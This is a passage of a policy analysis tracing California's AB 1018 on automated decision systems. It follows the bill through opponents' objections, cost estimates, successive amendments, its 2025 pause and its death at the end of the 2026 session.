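CalChamber's best example was staffing agencies. An agency may use software to search a database, a job board or the open internet, and get thousands of résumés from people who never applied for the job. CalChamber argued that the agency could not warn these people in advance, because the software had already run, and could not send each of them a personal explanation afterwards.

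Bauer-Kahan agreed in July to replace personalised advance notices with general ones. CalChamber complained in August that the new text merely allowed automatic replies, a reasonable criticism of that version. By September the bill let a deployer post a general notice on its website, which was close to the alternative CalChamber had suggested.

The disclosure after the decision remained a problem because it still had to go to each person and the exception for sorting résumés was too unclear to rely on. The Orange County Business Council explained in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026) that legislators limited this disclosure mainly to adverse outcomes in August 2026 and extended the deadline from five days to 30. The council called the changes "meaningful improvements" but still opposed a separate compliance regime for California. CalChamber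 continued to demand that legislators remove the notices, corrections and appeals.

On appeals, the Assembly committee's staff admitted that an employer often could not undo a decision once someone else had the job. Lenders said appeals would force them to return to a kind of manual underwriting that the mortgage industry had not regularly used for nearly three decades. But they assumed a stronger right than borrowers would have received. The bill did not require a human to review an appeal, so a lender could have run its software again.

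### Were trade secrets safe?

In its *Floor Alert* (2025), CalChamber's coalition told senators that the bill would force companies to give confidential information, "if not trade secrets", to auditors who might be competitors or foreign adversaries. But the bill let developers withhold trade secrets from auditors. CalChamber also wrote in August that developers would be liable for their auditors' failures, but the bill excluded auditing from the rule that made companies responsible for their contractors.

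The two trade groups had stronger arguments about the auditors themselves. CalChamber thought perhaps only one company could do the work. The Business Software Alliance noted that no professional body certified AI auditors, and that sharing large data sets with them could expose consumers' personal information. Bauer-Kahan had a separate bill, AB 1405, to enrol AI auditors with the state, and in July she postponed developers' audits until 2030 to give the market time to form. These were sensible responses, though they did not guarantee that there would be competent auditors by then. Legislators removed the audits from the bill in August 2026, which made the question moot.

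### Could the courts have complied?

The most concrete objections came from the courts. The Judicial Council of California explained in *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan), as amended July 17, 2025* (2025) that judges use software to estimate whether defendants will reoffend or miss court. State law requires some of these tools, including one for sex offenders called SARATSO. Nonprofits, universities and government bodies develop many of them, and the council believed these developers had neither the money nor the motive to comply with the bill. It feared that courts would lose the tools and that defendants would wait longer in jail.

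The council also runs MyCitations, an online service that lets drivers who can't afford their traffic fines ask for a reduction. Under AB 1018, the council itself would have been the service's developer, and each trial court would have been a deployer. Without new funding, the council would have had to break either AB 1018 or the law that created the service.

The danger was real, but the council's *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) exaggerated it by saying that courts "will not be able to properly sentence sex offenders." Read literally, the bill did not stop courts from using tools they already had, even if the developer did not complete its assessment. But a court that received no documents from the developer would have had to do the assessment itself. That would have been expensive, though state law already requires some of the work, through validation of pretrial tools at least every three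 years and an annual report on their accuracy by gender, race and ethnicity.

State bodies disagreed about which tools the bill covered. The council counted Static-99R, which assesses sex offenders' risk of reoffending. The corrections department also uses Static-99R but reported having nothing it considered an automated decision system.

The council asked legislators to exempt the whole judicial branch because its tools were already "generally well-regulated", but there are grounds to doubt this. The Assembly committee cited ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which found that Black defendants in a Florida county were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as high risk. Another tool, from Ohio, had been trained on only 452 defendants before other states adopted it. An amendment accepting the courts' existing validation in place of a new assessment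 would have been narrower than a full exemption. The September amendments shortened the storage of records, one of the council's complaints, but the council kept its position and its cost estimate of $200 million to $300 million a year.

### Was the bill too weak?

Some criticism came from people who wanted the bill to work. Inioluwa Deborah Raji of UC Berkeley, whose research includes auditing algorithms for bias, told CalMatters she doubted state agencies had the resources to enforce it. She still valued the bill's disclosures, because people cannot contest a decision if they do not know software made it.

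The Senate Judiciary Committee was also uneasy about the July 2025 concessions. It noted that Bauer-Kahan was dropping deployers' audits "despite the benefits of having this layer of oversight". Those audits would have compared a system's expected accuracy with its results on real people and checked for disparate impacts. Without them, the bill relied mainly on developers' predictions about their own products. The same amendments removed the right to opt out, which the supporters' April coalition letter had praised, though the letter had not asked for a right of individuals to sue. All 57 supporters listed in July were still listed in September, so they evidently preferred the weaker bill to none.

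Wang and colleagues, whom the Assembly committee cited, would go much further than AB 1018, though they were not writing about the bill. They examined 47 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour or outcomes and found in 2023 that such tools frequently fell well short of their claimed benefits. They argued that developers and deployers should have to show that their tools are not harmful. AB 1018 did not require this, and a developer that recorded poor accuracy could still have sold its system.

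## How did the bill move, why was it paused in 2025, and how did it die in 2026?

AB 1018 won every vote that legislators held on it. The bill's action history on FastDemocracy, a legislative tracking site, lists six, all in 2025:

| Date | Body | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 9 | 3 |
| 29 April | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 8 | 3 |
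| 23 May | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 10 | 3 |
| 2 June | Full Assembly | 50 | 16 |
| 15 July | Senate Judiciary Committee | 11 | 2 |
| 29 August | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 2 |

Thirteen Assembly members did not vote on 2 June, and the Senate received the bill the next day. Legislators amended the text five times that year, and the later amendments removed much of what companies and public agencies disliked. The official record does not show who asked for each change, so any link drawn below between an amendment and an objection is inferred from the opponents' earlier complaints.

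### The Assembly left the bill mostly intact

Bauer-Kahan cancelled a first hearing set for March and amended the bill on 10 April. The marked-up text, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1018* (2025), shows mostly tidying, such as listing internet access separately among the decisions and defining "credit score". One edit slightly broadened the bill to cover any system *designed* to make or facilitate an important decision, even if nobody had used it for one yet. CalChamber sent its first letter of opposition on 15 April.

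The next amendments, dated 1 May, followed the Assembly Judiciary Committee's vote. They added the clause that kept the bill's definitions of disparate impact and disparate treatment from changing civil rights law. This addressed part of CalChamber's complaint about new standards of discrimination.

LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1018 Compare Versions* (2025) compares the April and May texts. The May text was still much stricter than the September version. It let people opt out of the automated system before a decision became final. A deployer could refuse only in a medical emergency, or if it was a financial firm under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act making a decision about financial services. Deployers had to have their systems independently audited. Developers needed audits too, with no delay until 2030, and had to re-evaluate a system whenever they substantially modified it or fine-tuned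 it in a way that materially changed its uses or outputs.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which had held AB 331 two years earlier, put AB 1018 on its suspense file on 14 May. Bills with significant costs wait there until the committee decides on all of them together. The committee released AB 1018 nine days later without amending it.

### July: the opt-out and the deployers' audits go

Bauer-Kahan amended the bill again on 3 July, before its first Senate hearing. CalMatters reproduces the official digest for every version, and the digest's summary of the main duties did not change, so the bill still contained the opt-out and the deployers' audits when the Senate Judiciary Committee met on 15 July.

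The amendments of 17 July, which followed that hearing, removed both. They also postponed developers' audits until 2030 and limited developers' evaluations to one before release and one a year after that. A developer could therefore substantially modify a system and wait months before evaluating it again.

These changes were concessions to business. The audit changes addressed the trade groups' doubts about auditors, and the same round of amendments introduced the exemption for financial firms and the general advance notices. The opt-out would have been expensive because every deployer would have needed a second way to make the same decision.

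### What public bodies expected to pay

The bill then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which collected cost estimates from the agencies that would have had to comply with it or enforce it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reproduced them in September. The Water Board's, the Civil Rights Department's and the courts' figures have come up already. The others included:

- **Local agencies:** possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year across the state, because counties would have to review their tools for hiring, permitting, case management and other work
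- **The University of California's health systems:** $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year after that
- **The 12 departments of the state's health and human services agency:** between the low millions and the low tens of millions a year
- **The State Controller:** about $1.4 million in each of the first two years and $761,000 a year from the third, if it used such systems at all
- **The Department of Justice:** $2.5 million or less
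- **The Labor Commissioner:** possibly millions a year for enforcement

The committee gave the least detail about the largest costs, which were those to local agencies and the courts. It called both "unknown, potentially significant" and did not say how many systems were involved. Counties might also have claimed their costs back from the state. The Controller's estimate did include a number of staff, initially seven positions and later four.

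The August estimates that regulating state agencies' systems would cost many millions of dollars were also hard to reconcile with an earlier state finding. In May 2025, CalMatters reported, the Department of Technology had concluded that no state agency used a high-risk automated system. The department had looked only for high-risk systems, which explains only part of the discrepancy. Bauer-Kahan said the estimates surprised her.

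The committee passed the bill anyway on 29 August. All the estimates predate the amendments made a week later, which would have lowered some of the estimates.

### September: a new name for a weaker assessment

The amendments of 5 September changed the name of a developer's review of its own product from "performance evaluation" to "impact assessment". Earlier texts had used "impact assessment" for an independent auditor's report on a system already in use. Developers would have had to tell their customers about any material gap the report revealed between expected and observed accuracy, and about any unanticipated disparate impact. The July amendments abolished the audits behind these reports but left the clause about the reports in the text. Legislators deleted that clause in September.

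That review also shrank. Developers would no longer have to consider how fine-tuning might affect accuracy or bias, record what they had done to reduce the risk of unexpected disparities, or note disparities that deployers had reported to them. Deployers would get only a "high-level summary" of the evaluation, not the results they would have received under the July text. Along with this change, the bill dropped a provision that had let developers black out trade secrets in what they gave to deployers.

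Several of the other changes match known complaints. The exclusion for spreadsheets addressed the Water Board's complaint. Cutting the record-keeping period from ten years to five gave the Judicial Council part of what it wanted. Employers gained an exception for sorting résumés and the words "if feasible" in the duty to rectify a decision after a correction. The list of factors for judges to weigh when setting a penalty partly addressed CalChamber's concern about small firms.

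The exception for generative AI helped the state. The health and human services agency had warned that suppliers were building generative AI into many of its tools, and the Department of Finance thought the bill might apply to its pilot project using generative AI to help analyse bills. CalMatters noted that the exception could also spare major AI companies.

### The pause

By 8 September the bill was ready for a vote of the full Senate, where it needed 21 of 40 votes. On Friday 12 September, the day before the legislative year ended, Bauer-Kahan announced that she would hold it until 2026. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* cites more engagement with stakeholders and "productive conversations with the Governor's office" as the reasons. She called the pause a commitment to getting the legislation right, "not a retreat". The next day the Senate moved the bill to the inactive file at Senator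 Scott Wiener's request.

CalMatters reported that the delay would give Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, time to talk to Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, one of the bill's two sponsors, told CalMatters she thought the bill could have passed, but the decision was to pause it to work with the governor.

The author and a sponsor both gave the talks with Newsom as a reason for the delay. Neither said that he had threatened a veto, but his signature may have been in doubt, since there is little point in delaying a bill with enough votes to consult a governor who would sign it. It is also unknown whether the bill had enough votes. Bauer-Kahan spoke of "strong support across both houses", but the Senate never tested that, and authors often withdraw bills to avoid losing. Gordon described intense lobbying by opponents that week,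 but nobody has shown that it changed any senator's mind.

Wiener's role was probably procedural. He had voted for the bill in the Judiciary Committee, and a senator has to handle an Assembly member's bill on the Senate floor.

The pause made AB 1018 a two-year bill. It kept its Assembly vote and committee approvals, and the Senate could take it up again until the end of August 2026.

### What came back in August 2026

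The bill stayed on the inactive file for more than eleven months. The Senate took it off on 21 August 2026, ten days before the session ended. It amended the bill on the floor that day and again on 28 August, so no committee held a hearing on the new text.

| | 5 September 2025 | 21 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas covered | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| Impact assessments | Yearly | None | None |
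| Independent audits | From 2030 | None | None |
| Disclosure after the decision | Within 5 days, whatever the outcome | Within 30 days, adverse outcomes only | As on 21 August, with most details only on request |
| Correction and appeal | After any covered decision | After adverse outcomes | After adverse outcomes, if the deployer has more than 25 employees |
| Who could sue | Attorney General, Civil Rights Department, Labor Commissioner, some local lawyers | The same | Attorney General only |
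| Time to fix a violation before a lawsuit | None | None | Usually 60 days, until 2030 |

The seven remaining areas were employment, education, housing, health care and health insurance, financial services, other insurance, and access to government benefits or services. The bill no longer covered criminal justice or government penalties, which excluded the courts' risk assessment tools and probably their MyCitations service. Elections, utilities, child protection and legal services were also removed. Within education, the bill no longer covered exam proctoring or cheating detection.

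An "adverse outcome" was a decision that denied, ended or materially reduced someone's access to an opportunity or service. Terms materially worse than those offered to similar people also counted, but only if they were reasonably likely to limit, delay, effectively deny or otherwise fundamentally alter access. Rejecting a rental applicant would qualify, but charging her a higher rent might not, and she would have trouble finding out what the landlord had offered to others.

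The new text was especially favorable to hospitals. It exempted health care providers and insurers covered by HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, and their contractors from most of the bill's requirements. They would still have had to give people a general notice before a decision, and the bill still applied in full to their decisions about employment and about patients' eligibility for financial assistance. But the exemption covered one of the supporters' two main examples, the risk score that underestimated Black patients' needs. A hospital would have had to tell patients that it used such a score, but not to explain the result or hear an appeal, and nobody would have had to test the score for bias.

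This version of the bill would not have required anyone to test anything. A developer's remaining duties were to give deployers instructions, an explanation of when they could fine-tune the system, and the technical information they needed to comply, and to keep copies. The text still defined "disparate impact" and "disparate treatment" but did not require anyone to look for either. Another sign of haste was that the exemption for financial firms referred to a paragraph that no longer existed after the renumbering.

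### Concessions that missed the main objections

CalChamber's floor alert from that month listed changes the amendments had not made, including giving the Attorney General sole power to enforce the law and giving businesses 60 days to correct violations. The text of 28 August made both changes. The Attorney General could skip the 60 days if a violation was knowing, if no cure seemed possible, or if the violator was a developer with an earlier violation or notice on its record. The last exception did not apply to deployers. The same text exempted software that certified laboratories use to interpret test results, so CalChamber's example of the kidney function formula no longer applied.

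The limit of 25 employees was a partial concession to CalChamber, which had asked the bill to exempt businesses with up to 100 employees from all of its duties. A firm with 20 employees would still have had to send notices, but a job applicant it rejected could not have demanded a correction or an appeal.

But these were not the demands CalChamber had ranked highest. Its first was to limit the bill to tools that replace human decisions, and its second was to remove the notices and the rights to correct and appeal. The final text, as GovBuddy printed it, still covered systems that assist or facilitate a decision. It kept reduced versions of the notices and appeals, and it did not stop cities and counties from making their own rules. Bauer-Kahan had given up the testing of systems, which was meant to find bias before it harmed anyone, without meeting her main opponents' top two demands.

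The Orange County Business Council objected to any separate California rules because it thought they would discourage small and midsize firms from adopting AI. No amendment to the bill could have met that objection.

### The last day

On 30 August the bill returned to third reading, the stage at which the full Senate can vote. It had been amended on 28 August, and California's constitution requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so the Senate could not vote until 31 August, the last day of the session. The Assembly would then have had to approve the Senate's changes.

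According to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026), the Senate passed dozens of other Assembly bills on 31 August, and the Assembly accepted many of the Senate's changes before it finished. Those bills included Bauer-Kahan's own AB 2047, on 3D-printed firearms, which passed the Senate by 29 votes to 10, and AB 1331, a workplace surveillance bill that had also stalled in 2025. The summary, which runs into 1 September, lists no action on AB 1018. The California Hospital Association's bill tracker lists the bill as dead.

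Neither source gives a reason, and Bauer-Kahan does not appear to have published one. The late start clearly hurt the bill's chances, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Senate found time for so many other bills. She may have lacked the votes, expected a veto, or decided that what remained of the bill was not worth passing. Nothing in the public record makes one of these explanations more likely than the others.

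The legislature did pass narrower AI bills that year. SB 947, on automated firing and discipline, cleared the Senate by 29 votes to 9 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947*, 2026). It bars employers from relying solely on software for these decisions. It also requires them to notify a worker when they relied mainly on software and to describe the data they used if the worker asks (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). Employers also may not use software to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against those workers. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed limits on how technology can be used to fire workers, which must include SB 947. Two bills on independent AI audits also passed, AB 1405 by Bauer-Kahan and SB 813 by Senator McNerney.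 Newsom had signed bills on that subject by mid-September, according to Tobey and colleagues. California thus began to address the lack of qualified auditors, which had been one of the best arguments against AB 1018's audits, just after legislators had taken those audits out of the bill.

A bill still pending when the two-year session ends cannot carry over into the next one, so Bauer-Kahan would have to introduce a new bill and move it through both houses. As of early December 2026, she does not appear to have announced one. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so any new bill would go to a different governor.
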